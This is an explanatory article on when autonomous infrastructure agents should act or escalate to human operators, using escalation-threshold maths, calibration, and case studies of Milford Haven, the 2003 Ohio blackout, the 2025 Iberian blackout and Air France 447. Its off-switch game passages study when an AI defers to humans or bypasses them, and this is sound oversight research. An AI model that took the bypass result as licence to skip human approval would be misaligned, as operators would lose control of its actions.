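# When an autonomous infrastructure agent should defer to a human operator

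## The decision to act or to ask

An infrastructure agent is software that monitors a service, such as a power grid, payment network, vehicle fleet or cloud platform, and can change how the service runs. Some agents only recommend changes to the people on duty. Others open circuit breakers, block payments or restart servers themselves. Even the most independent agents usually work alongside human operators, so at each step an agent can either act on its own judgement or defer, which means leaving the decision to a human. Sending the decision to that person is called escalating.

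Suppose an agent helps run a regional transmission grid. A storm knocks out one line, and its power shifts to a neighbouring line, which now carries more than its rated load. The overload makes the line heat up and sag. If nothing changes, protective equipment will eventually disconnect it, and its load will shift to other lines that may not have the capacity to carry it. The agent plans to raise output at one power station and lower it at another to bring the flow back under the limit. It estimates a 93% chance that the plan is right. An operator in the control room could check the plan, but she would need several minutes, during which the line would keep heating.

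Either choice can do harm. A missed escalation occurs when the agent goes ahead with a bad plan that the operator would have caught. A needless escalation occurs when the agent interrupts her over a good plan, and the line trips while she reads. Always asking would prevent missed escalations but cause needless ones, and never asking would do the reverse, so a designer has to decide how many of one to accept in order to avoid the other.

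### Three reasons to ask

The grid agent may be unsure what to do. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to answer and separates two sources of doubt. Ambiguity means that the model cannot recover the right answer from its inputs, perhaps because a sensor on the neighbouring line has failed, and more training data of the same sort may not help. Novelty means that the case looks unlike anything in the training data, as when a storm splits the network into a shape the agent never trained on. Novelty is probably more dangerous, because a model that extrapolates badly may still report high confidence. The survey also describes a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data and withholds unfamiliar ones from the model, without relying on the model's confidence.

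The agent may also lack the authority to act. It could be 99.9% sure that cutting power to 4,000 homes will save the line, while the grid company reserves that step for a shift supervisor. The agent has to escalate any action that isn't on its list of permitted actions, however confident it is.

Some actions cannot be undone. An operator can reverse a change in a power station's output within minutes, but not the destruction of a transformer. A designer can deal with this by assigning a large penalty to errors of this kind, or by requiring approval for such actions however confident the agent is. The agent weighs the penalty along with its uncertainty when it decides whether to act, whereas an approval requirement overrides that calculation.

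### The simplest rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_err the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c_ask the cost of taking up the operator's time. Assume for now that the operator is always right and answers at once, and that a correct action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 - p) × c_err, and asking costs c_ask. Asking is cheaper when c_ask < (1 - p) × c_err, which rearranges to:

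p < 1 - c_ask/c_err

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If the agent's estimated probability of being right is below it, the agent asks; otherwise it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost if the agent's estimate is accurate. If a wrong action on the grid costs $200,000 and a question costs $500, one error costs as much as 400 questions, so the agent should act only if its chance of being wrong is at most one in 400. The threshold is therefore 99.75%, and the agent should refer a plan with a 93% chance of being right to the operator.

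The rule goes back to pattern recognition. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the best trade-off for a recognition system that may reject an unclear input instead of guessing. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule that a system should reject an input when its confidence falls below a level determined by how bad rejecting is compared with making an error. Suppose the system faces a yes-or-no question and rejecting is a fifth as bad as an error. It then answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. If rejecting is more than half as bad as an error, the system never rejects, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

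To apply Chow's rule, a system only needs to know whether its probability of being correct is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Getting the side right is easy when the threshold is 0.8 but hard when it is 0.9975.

### When the confidence estimate is wrong

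The agent has only an estimate of p. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success: a well-calibrated agent is right in nine out of ten decisions to which it assigns 90% confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider an estimate with a constant bias μ, so that the agent reports p + μ when the true value is p. The agent acts whenever p + μ reaches the threshold, which is equivalent to comparing p with a threshold that is lower by μ. They prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

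On the grid, an agent that is overconfident by one percentage point acts when the true probability is only 98.75%, instead of the intended 99.75%. At 98.75%, acting has an expected cost of $2,500, while asking costs $500. An agent that is underconfident by one point would need a true probability of 100.75% to act, so it asks about everything, and its coverage, the share of decisions it takes without asking, falls to zero. Thresholds this close to 100% leave almost no room for error in the estimate. They are also hard to check, because at an error rate of one in 400, a log of a thousand decisions contains only two or three mistakes.

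A larger bias puts more cases on the wrong side of the threshold, including cases further from it, where each wrong choice does more harm. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, the total loss grows with the square of the bias. Language models seem to be overconfident more often than underconfident. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and test condition they examined.

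A designer who knew μ could subtract it, but real errors vary from one kind of case to another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule with a single threshold does not give the best trade-off when errors vary in this way. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of cases. A grid company might set a stricter threshold for switching lines than for adjusting power stations if the agent's record is worse at switching. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds take more data to set. The alternative is to correct the confidence scores until one threshold works for every class.

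*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) sets an upper limit on the average extra cost of deciding from inaccurate probability estimates. The limit applies to a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through. If the small model uses the threshold at which handing over and finishing alone cost the same, the average extra cost per decision is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. For example, if an error costs $200,000 and the average gap is one percentage point, the extra cost averages at most $2,000 per decision.

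Good calibration on average does not guarantee a small gap. An agent that reports 93% for every plan and is right 93% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the plans an operator ought to see. Shaikh therefore recommends judging estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which also penalises a failure to tell good cases from bad.

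The worst cases are those where the model is confident but wrong. Shaikh simulated them by giving up to 30% of the small model's failing cases the same warning signals as its successes. At 30%, the accuracy of the whole system fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also escalated less often, in 37% of cases instead of 47%, because the disguised failures looked like successes. Adjusting the threshold cannot recover these cases, since the signal does not distinguish them from successes.

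### When the human is slow or wrong

An operator who is always right and answers at once does not exist. Let her be right with probability h, and let the wait cost d, which on the grid covers the strain on the hot line and the risk that it trips before she replies. Asking now costs c_ask + d + (1 - h) × c_err: her time, the delay, and the chance that she too gets it wrong. Acting still costs (1 - p) × c_err. The agent should act when:

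p ≥ h - (c_ask + d)/c_err

If the operator is right 95% of the time and waiting for her costs $8,000, the confidence the agent needs to act without asking falls from 99.75% to 90.75%. The agent is 93% confident about the overloaded line, so it should now act. Acting has an expected cost of $14,000. Asking has an expected cost of $18,500, made up of $500 for her time, $8,000 for the delay and $10,000 for her possible mistake.

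| Operator is right (h) | Cost of waiting (d) | Agent acts when p is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | 99.75% |
| 95% | $0 | 94.75% |
| 95% | $8,000 | 90.75% |
| 80% | $8,000 | 75.75% |
| 95% | $190,000 | any value: it never asks |

*Cost of an error: $200,000. Cost of asking: $500.*

The threshold can never rise above h, because however much an error costs, the agent gains nothing by passing a decision to someone less likely to get it right. Setting a high cost for irreversible errors therefore has a limited effect. Raising c_err tenfold, to $2 million, moves the threshold only from 90.75% to about 94.6%, just below the operator's 95%. If c_err is $5,000, for a mistake the operator can fix in minutes, the agent should never ask, because asking costs more than the error. A designer who wants a human to approve every irreversible step, even when the agent is more likely to be right, needs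 a reason from outside this formula, such as accountability.

The last row of the table describes a line that will almost certainly trip before the operator can answer. In that case even a poor plan is better than waiting, but the agent may not have the authority to act. An agent that may not cut power without approval will do nothing when waiting is most damaging, unless the company has granted it emergency powers in advance or given it a safe fallback action to take while it waits for an answer or if none comes. How long it should wait before using the fallback is a separate question.

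Designers also have to measure h on the plans that the agent finds difficult. The operator may be right about 95% of all plans but only 85% of the difficult ones, since the same missing sensor can mislead both the operator and the agent. With h at 85%, the threshold drops to 80.75%. Shaikh arrives at a rule of the same form for the small model's final step, with the stronger model in the operator's place. In Shaikh's simulation, the stronger model was assumed to be right about 90% of the time however hard the task, and the two models together reached 96%. Shaikh tells readers to give that advantage no weight because it comes from this assumption.

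The agent can often collect more evidence before deciding whether to act or ask. In Shaikh's simulation, the small model worked through 40 steps, each of which revealed a little more about whether it would succeed. A rule that compared only "hand over now" with "finish alone" handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and the system got 93.4% right. A rule that also counted the value of further evidence handed over 40%, and the system got 96.0% right while using less compute. The second rule's threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the run, then jumped to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive.

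A grid agent that can take another line reading every few seconds should likewise wait a while before asking. But an operator, unlike Shaikh's stronger model, performs worse when asked late. Each minute the agent spends making sure leaves her less time to understand the problem, so a late question lowers h.

### Doubt about what people want

So far the agent has been unsure about facts, such as whether the plan will reduce the flow. It can also be unsure what people want. The operators might rather run the line hot for an hour than pay a factory to shut down, and the agent can't learn that preference from sensor readings.

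*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this doubt as a game in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human allow or stop it. The robot wants what is best for the human but does not know how much the action is worth to her. If she always chooses correctly, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad, because she stops it only when it would do harm. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and -10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and proposing is worth 7. If she makes the wrong call one time in ten, proposing is worth 6. If she makes it three times in ten, proposing is worth 4, the same as acting at once, because she is then right 70% of the time, as the robot would be if it simply acted. The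 paper's example of a human who should not get the choice is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car, since the car's task is clear and the child cannot judge the driving. When the human can err, deferring helps only if the agent is itself unsure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirms this for agents that learn preferences from examples. In 1,000 simulated games, an agent that kept a single best guess about the human's preferences, with no measure of doubt, never deferred.

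The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, but an operator doesn't know everything that an agent with thousands of sensors does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and gives an example about deleting files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows whether its code suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and -1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly; new code is worth +5 on the new system and -5 on the old one, which it crashes. If the agent always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4.

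So an agent can do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational human. Much of the trouble arises because the agent asks only for approval, without telling the human what it has seen. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the agent can share everything it has observed, leaving every decision to the human is optimal again. This suggests that when the agent escalates a decision to the grid operator, it should include the line loads, the plan and the reason for doubt, though this helps only to the extent that she has time to read them.

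### Levels of automation

Designers often decide in advance whether an agent will act or ask by fixing a level of automation for a whole task. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, sets out a scale of ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Levels five and six matter most for escalation. At level five, the computer carries out its plan only if the human approves. At level six, it tells her the plan in time for her to stop it and goes ahead unless she does. The two designs behave alike while she is paying attention, but if she is too busy to respond, the computer acts only at level six.

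*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) adds that one system can have different levels of automation for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A grid agent might read the sensors and calculate the flows without human involvement but need approval before it acts on a power station. Under the threshold rule, the agent acts on some overloaded lines and asks about others as p, h and d change, whereas at a fixed level it would treat them all alike. Researchers call varying the level in this way adjustable autonomy.

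Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to clear forty overloads a month by hand, and now sees only the two the agent sends her, gets less practice and may know the network less well when the next one arrives. Her h then depends partly on the agent's coverage, and a figure the company measured before installing the agent may be too high a year later.

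## Alarms in two control rooms: Milford Haven 1994 and Ohio 2003

The control-room alarm is an old and simple form of automatic escalation. An engineer sets a limit for a sensor reading, and when the reading crosses it, a sound or a flashing line on a screen alerts the operator, who decides what to do. An alarm system is much cruder than the grid agent described above because it does not estimate its own chance of being right and never acts by itself. It can still fail in the same two ways, by alerting the operator too often or by not doing so when it should. Alarms went off too often at a Welsh oil refinery in 1994 and failed to go off in an Ohio control room in 2003.

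### A refinery with too many alarms

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit, and staff then shut down the units it fed, except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An explosion occurred about five hours after the storm disturbed the plant.

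*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes how the accident happened. A valve at the outlet of a process vessel had closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with liquid hydrocarbon. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed to carry so much liquid. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, and the resulting cloud ignited about 110 metres away. The fires burned until Tuesday evening.

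The operators had five hours to act, but they couldn't see what was wrong. According to HSE, the screens gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it would probably have revealed the blocked outlet, even with the valve indicator wrong. Instead, the operators had a stream of separate alarms. In its full investigation report of 1997, HSE counted 275 of them in roughly the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Almost nine in ten of the alarms configured on the system were labelled high priority, so the label was little help in choosing which to read first.

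The threshold rule assumed that a question places a fixed burden on the operator, but in an alarm flood each new alarm makes all the others harder to deal with. The operator takes longer to reach each one and is more likely to misjudge it. An engineer configuring a single alarm doesn't see this. He can picture the harm if the operator misses his event, so he sets a cautious limit and marks the alarm as high priority. Each alarm may be justified on its own, but together they may still leave the operators unable to use the system.

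HSE also lists the attempts to keep the cracker running when staff should have shut it down. They could have shut it down without finding the faulty valve. Even without knowing which of 275 alarms mattered, an operator could have recognized that she had lost track of the plant, and a rule to stop the unit at that point would have given her something useful to do.

### A limit on interruptions

The Milford Haven accident helped persuade the process industries to limit how often a control system may alert an operator. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, and EEMUA (2024) is the fourth edition. The American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. Honeywell's *Alarm Management Standards* describes the international standard, IEC 62682, as a 2014 adaptation of ISA-18.2. IEC (2022) is the second edition of IEC 62682.

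The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm narrowly in its glossary, as an indication of a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that requires no action belongs in a log. An alarm that gives the operator nothing to do is a needless escalation built into the design, and engineers should remove it.

The limits themselves are numerical, and a company can check them against its alarm log. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists typical values:

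| Measure | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | under 12 an hour | over 18 an hour |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | over 10 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Low-priority alarms | about 80% | under 50% |
| Medium-priority alarms | about 15% | over 25% |
| High-priority alarms | about 5% | over 15% |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | under 5 on any day | over 5 |

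*Typical performance limits for an alarm system, from Emerson.*

An average of 12 alarms an hour, or one every five minutes, is the most an operator can manage over a long period, according to the magazine Chemical Engineering's summary of the standards. The standards recommend about half that rate for normal operation. IChemE (2021) reports that the international standard allows an average of one alarm every ten minutes, while EEMUA 191 sets a lower limit.

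A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and, in IChemE's definition, ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap keeps the system from entering and leaving the flood state every time the rate wavers around ten. Milford Haven's final rate was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, 25 times the threshold for a flood. One operator spending five minutes on each of the 275 alarms would have needed about 23 hours.

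Chemical Engineering says these numbers rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the standards committees, and recommends them as a starting point. The averages can also hide the hours that matter most. One per cent of a 30-day month is a little over seven hours, so a refinery could spend all five hours of an emergency like Milford Haven's in alarm flood and still meet the monthly target, and only the limit on the worst ten minutes would reveal the problem.

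Alarm priorities seem harder to control than the total number of alarms. At 12 alarms an hour, a 5% share of high-priority alarms means about one every 100 minutes, which is rare enough for an operator to drop everything and respond. In a dissertation that compared two companies' alarm records with the standards, Hills found that the high-priority share averaged five to six times the recommended level. If that level is 5%, then 25% to 30% of the alarms were marked high-priority. This is probably for the reason described above, that no engineer wants to be the person who ranked a fatal event as medium.

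A company that adds a software agent to a control room should count the agent's questions towards the hourly limit on alarms, since the same person answers both. An attention budget applies the same idea to the agent by capping how often it may call on an operator. Neither limit prevents a backlog when many machines have the same problem at once and all their requests join one queue.

### A control room with no alarms

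On 14 August 2003, operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had the opposite problem. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon from computer records, interviews and recorded phone calls.

It was hot, demand was fairly high, and a power station unit at Eastlake on Lake Erie had shut down at 13:31. Soon after 14:14, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event. New readings piled up behind it and overflowed the memory set aside for them. From then on the program produced no alarms, on screen or on paper. The operators did not know it had failed, because nobody had set up an alarm for that failure. The rest of the control system went on collecting mostly accurate data, so if they had known, they could have checked the grid by paging through their displays.

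In the next two hours FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power towards Cleveland. None was loaded above its emergency rating. Each touched a tree that the company had let grow too tall, and protective equipment disconnected it (a "trip"). Each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. | They may not have noticed until much later. |
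| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects. | A neighbouring utility calls at 14:32, but they have no alarm for it. |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails. | The automatic page goes to computer staff. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails. | The page again goes only to computer staff. |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating. | They have no alarm. |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen. | Nobody checks with them that the alarms work. |
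| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating. | They have no alarm. |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for the last time. | The neighbouring utility tells them at 15:45. |
| 15:42 | An operator reports to computer staff that nothing is updating. | At least one operator now suspects the computers. |
| 16:06 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line trips, and the cascade begins. | They have never declared an emergency. |

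*Times are Eastern Daylight Time. An operator's log also mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force could not establish when he wrote the entry.*

By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

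American Electric Power, the neighbouring utility that owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, called FirstEnergy about the line at 14:32 and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. Around 15:35, two power stations, a dispatcher, another FirstEnergy control centre and the regional coordinator also called. The operators began to suspect a problem but thought it was on somebody else's system.

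Dismissing the first call was reasonable. Suppose that after one call an operator thinks a mistaken caller is 100 times as likely as a real trip that her alarms missed. Suppose also that each further call about something her screens don't show is ten times as likely if the alarms have failed as if they are working. The second call cuts the odds in favor of mistaken callers to 10 to 1, and the third makes them even. After the fourth, failed alarms are ten times as likely as mistaken callers.

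FirstEnergy's control room had taken at least seven such calls by about 15:36. Several concerned the same disturbances, so the calls were not fully independent and each should have counted for somewhat less than in this example. The company's alarms had also failed before, which was a reason to start from lower odds than 100 to 1. But no one person had all the evidence. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the operators rarely passed the clues on to one another. They kept separate handwritten logs, one of them worked across the hall from the others, and the room had no wall map that would have made a lost line obvious to everyone.

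### The regional coordinator's blind spot

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the reliability coordinator for the area, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed, and it ran its own model of the grid. A program called a state estimator combines thousands of measurements into a consistent picture of voltages and flows. A second program then works out what would overload if one more line or power station failed. Operators need that second result because a grid can be within all its limits and still be one failure away from exceeding them.

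At about 12:15, MISO's estimator produced results with too much error because its model did not show that a line in Indiana was out of service. An analyst switched off the five-minute automatic run to find the fault. He found it and got good results by hand at about 13:00, but forgot to switch the automatic run back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped in southern Ohio, outside MISO's area, and the estimator failed again because the model still showed that line in service. A MISO operator wrongly confirmed that it was. The tools produced good results again at 15:41 and were fully back on automatic at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

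MISO did receive data showing that breakers had opened on Harding–Chamberlin, the first line to trip for good. But its screens showed only that some switches had changed position, and an operator had to look up which line they belonged to. Nobody did so until that evening. An alarm that gives only a switch number leaves part of the diagnosis to the operator, who may not get to it on a busy afternoon.

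### Checking that the alarms still work

FirstEnergy's operators had no way to tell whether their control room was quiet because the grid was healthy or because the alarms had stopped working. The standard remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at fixed intervals for as long as it is working. A separate device raises an alarm if the signal doesn't arrive, so a crashed program cannot suppress the warning.

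The North American reliability standard *TOP-010-1* now requires each transmission operator to have a monitor that notifies its system operators when the program that processes real-time alarms has failed. The choice of recipient matters because when FirstEnergy's servers went down, they automatically paged computer staff, who started repairs without telling the people running the grid.

The heartbeat also has to test the whole path from an incoming fault to the operator's screen. The alarm program stalled at about 14:14, but its server ran until 14:41, so a heartbeat from the server alone would have looked normal for almost half an hour. When staff restarted the server at 15:08, the diagnostics confirmed that every expected program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. To catch this, a monitor feeds in an artificial fault every minute or so and checks that the matching alarm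 appears on the screen.

The control system moved the stalled alarm program to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Redundancy protects against a broken machine, but a software fault can carry over to the backup. An independent check has to use something that does not share the fault. American Electric Power and MISO were still receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy throughout the afternoon, so a program at either of them could have compared open breakers with the alarms FirstEnergy had logged and reported the mismatch.

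Operators can also mistake stale data for good data. After the servers failed, pens in the control room kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone reported it. A display should show the age of each reading. MISO's forgotten switch would also have been easier to spot if the screen had shown that the last automatic estimate was two hours old.

A long gap between alarms is some evidence that the alarm system has failed. If a control room averages six alarms an hour and they arrive independently, the chance of 88 minutes without one, the time from 14:14 to 15:42, is about one in 6,600. Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this, but a program could still have flagged the silence as suspicious. This check is less useful when an improved alarm system produces fewer alarms. At one alarm an hour, the chance of an 88-minute gap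 is 23%, so the gap would be very weak evidence of a failure. A company that cuts its alarms to meet the standards therefore needs a heartbeat signal more than it did before. The same is true of an agent that rarely escalates, since its operators will be used to hearing nothing from it.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also recommended that computer staff tell operators and get their consent before changing how well a monitoring tool works. It recommended that both groups train to recognise abnormal behaviour in the automation, and that regulators require annual independent tests of control systems.

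### Minutes and seconds

With working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have had about an hour to act, from the first permanent line loss at 15:05 to the loss of the Sammis–Star line at 16:06. The rules allowed 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive one more failure. The most effective remedy was to cut off customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of the company's load, before Sammis–Star tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. Elsewhere in its report, however, the task force doubted whether this would still have worked after 15:46.

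FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to cut load, but they may not have had the means. The company had no automatic scheme for doing so and could disconnect few customers by remote control, so crews would have had to do much of the switching on site. The operators also had no simulator training for such an emergency. After the blackout, the industry's reliability council required the company to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an order. Without that ability, the operators might have been unable to stop the lines from failing even with a prompt and accurate alarm.

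Once the Sammis–Star line disconnected, it was too late for human decisions. For about three minutes the grid settled after each new loss. From 16:09 the trips came faster, and the cascade was over three minutes later. Sammis–Star had no short circuit, but its automatic protective relay measured heavy current and low voltage and disconnected the line as though it had one. Similar relays on other lines spread the failure. Meanwhile, automatic load shedding helped to keep the supply stable in parts of the north-east that had split from the rest of the grid.

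The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal left operators even less time to act. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and attributed it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026). Operators could do much more at some stages of the blackout than at others.

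Operators had minutes to act during the oscillations, which came in two spells, starting at 12:03 and 12:19. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, they took measures such as reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines. These calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage. The first generators tripped at 12:32, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. Most of the large losses came in the last half minute. When voltage rises too far, protective equipment disconnects generators, and if those generators were helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further and more generators are disconnected. Automatic schemes cut off customers in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. The two countries lost their entire national loads, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, and needed 16 and 12 hours to restore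 supply.

An operator called by an agent at 12:32 would have needed perhaps a minute just to understand the question. People could influence those 90 seconds only through earlier decisions, such as the voltage at which generators disconnect and the order in which customers lose power. The agent would have needed to ask in the half hour before, and a useful message would have covered voltage as well as the oscillations, because the remedy for one was making the other worse.

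## The autopilot that handed back control: Air France 447

People could do nothing useful in the last 90 seconds of the Iberian blackout, but the pilots of Air France flight 447 had almost three times as long. On 1 June 2009, their autopilot disconnected because its speed readings had become unreliable, which is a sensible reason to defer. The aircraft was stalling within about a minute, although its engines and control surfaces worked normally to the end. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

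France's air accident investigator, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders 23 months after the crash. Its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) uses them to reconstruct what the computers, displays and pilots did.

### From cruise to stall

The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, at 35,000 feet, with a captain and two co-pilots who took turns to rest. At about 02:02 UTC, with the less experienced co-pilot flying, the captain went to rest without leaving instructions for the storms ahead.

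The A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. At about 02:10:04 their readings began to drop, probably because ice crystals had blocked them. The autopilot needs at least two speed sources that agree, so at 02:10:05 it disconnected and sounded an alarm. The automatic thrust control also disconnected within seconds.

The flight control computers also compare the three speeds. They ignore one that strays from the others, but if the other two disagree, or the agreed value falls by more than 30 knots in a second, they switch from "normal law" to "alternate law". These are sets of rules for turning the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, even if he pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law replaces that protection with a stall warning.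 A wing stalls, losing lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

The co-pilot took the controls, overcorrected a roll and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 02:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned at about 02:11:42, it was dropping at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, and none of the three pilots identified the stall.

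The original fault was brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds. When the BEA simulated the first 54 seconds without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

### What the computers detected and what the pilots saw

The computers had much of the information that the crew needed, but the cockpit displayed mostly its consequences.

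| What the computers registered | What the crew saw or heard |
|---|---|
| Several speed readings had dropped suddenly, a sign of blocked probes. | Messages reported the loss of the autopilot, automatic thrust and normal law. None gave the cause. |
| They could no longer calculate the limit speeds. | A message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. |
| The angle of attack was close to a stall, then far beyond it. | The stall warning sounded, but no display gave the angle. |
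| Two speed readings agreed again. | Guidance bars reappeared in a new mode and at times pointed nose-up. |
| Measured speed was below 60 knots, so they treated the angle of attack as invalid. | The stall warning stopped. |

The 60-knot limit prevents false warnings when the airflow is too weak for the angle sensors to work reliably, but it made the warning misleading in a deep stall. With the nose high, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it again.

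The cockpit was also noisy. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, another alert sounded for 34 seconds. One of the pilots pressed a lit button, perhaps to silence the alert, but the unlit button beside it was the one that would have worked.

"Automation Surprises", a 1997 chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings, describes events in which operators do not know what an automated system is doing, or why, and may believe it is doing something else. These surprises are most likely when the system can act without instructions and gives little feedback about what it has done. The return of the guidance bars on flight 447 fits this description well. The bars had shown how to hold the cruising altitude. When they returned, they showed how to hold a rate of climb, and only small text at the top of the display indicated the change.

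Other crews miss such text too. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots during a simulated flight and found that they often failed to notice when the automation changed mode. Designers who rely on a small label to show who controls what should expect operators to miss it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", writing mainly about process plants. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only the parts they understand, so the operator still has to do the parts that were too hard to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

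Taking over requires more skill than routine work, because something has already gone wrong. But operators keep their skills through practice, and automation has taken over the routine work that provided it. They also need to know the current state of the process. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand already knows it, but one who has only been watching must work it out before she can act safely. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Watching is not an adequate substitute for manual control, because people struggle to pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

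Better automation can make the remaining human job harder, because pilots whose autopilot fails once in a career get almost no practice at taking over. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

The co-pilot flying the A330 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Five minutes of manual flying around each would total less than three hours, none of it at cruising altitude. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained in manual handling at high altitude. They had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator, but the scenario was familiar and set shortly after take-off. According to some Air France pilots, the exercise also lacked the stream of messages that a real failure produces.

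### How well people take over

The most extensive measurements of handover come from cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in "Determinants of take-over time from automated driving". Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene after a request or a hazard. They were slower when holding a device such as a phone, and faster when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. An average over practised drivers therefore underestimates how long someone would take to respond to their first failure in years.

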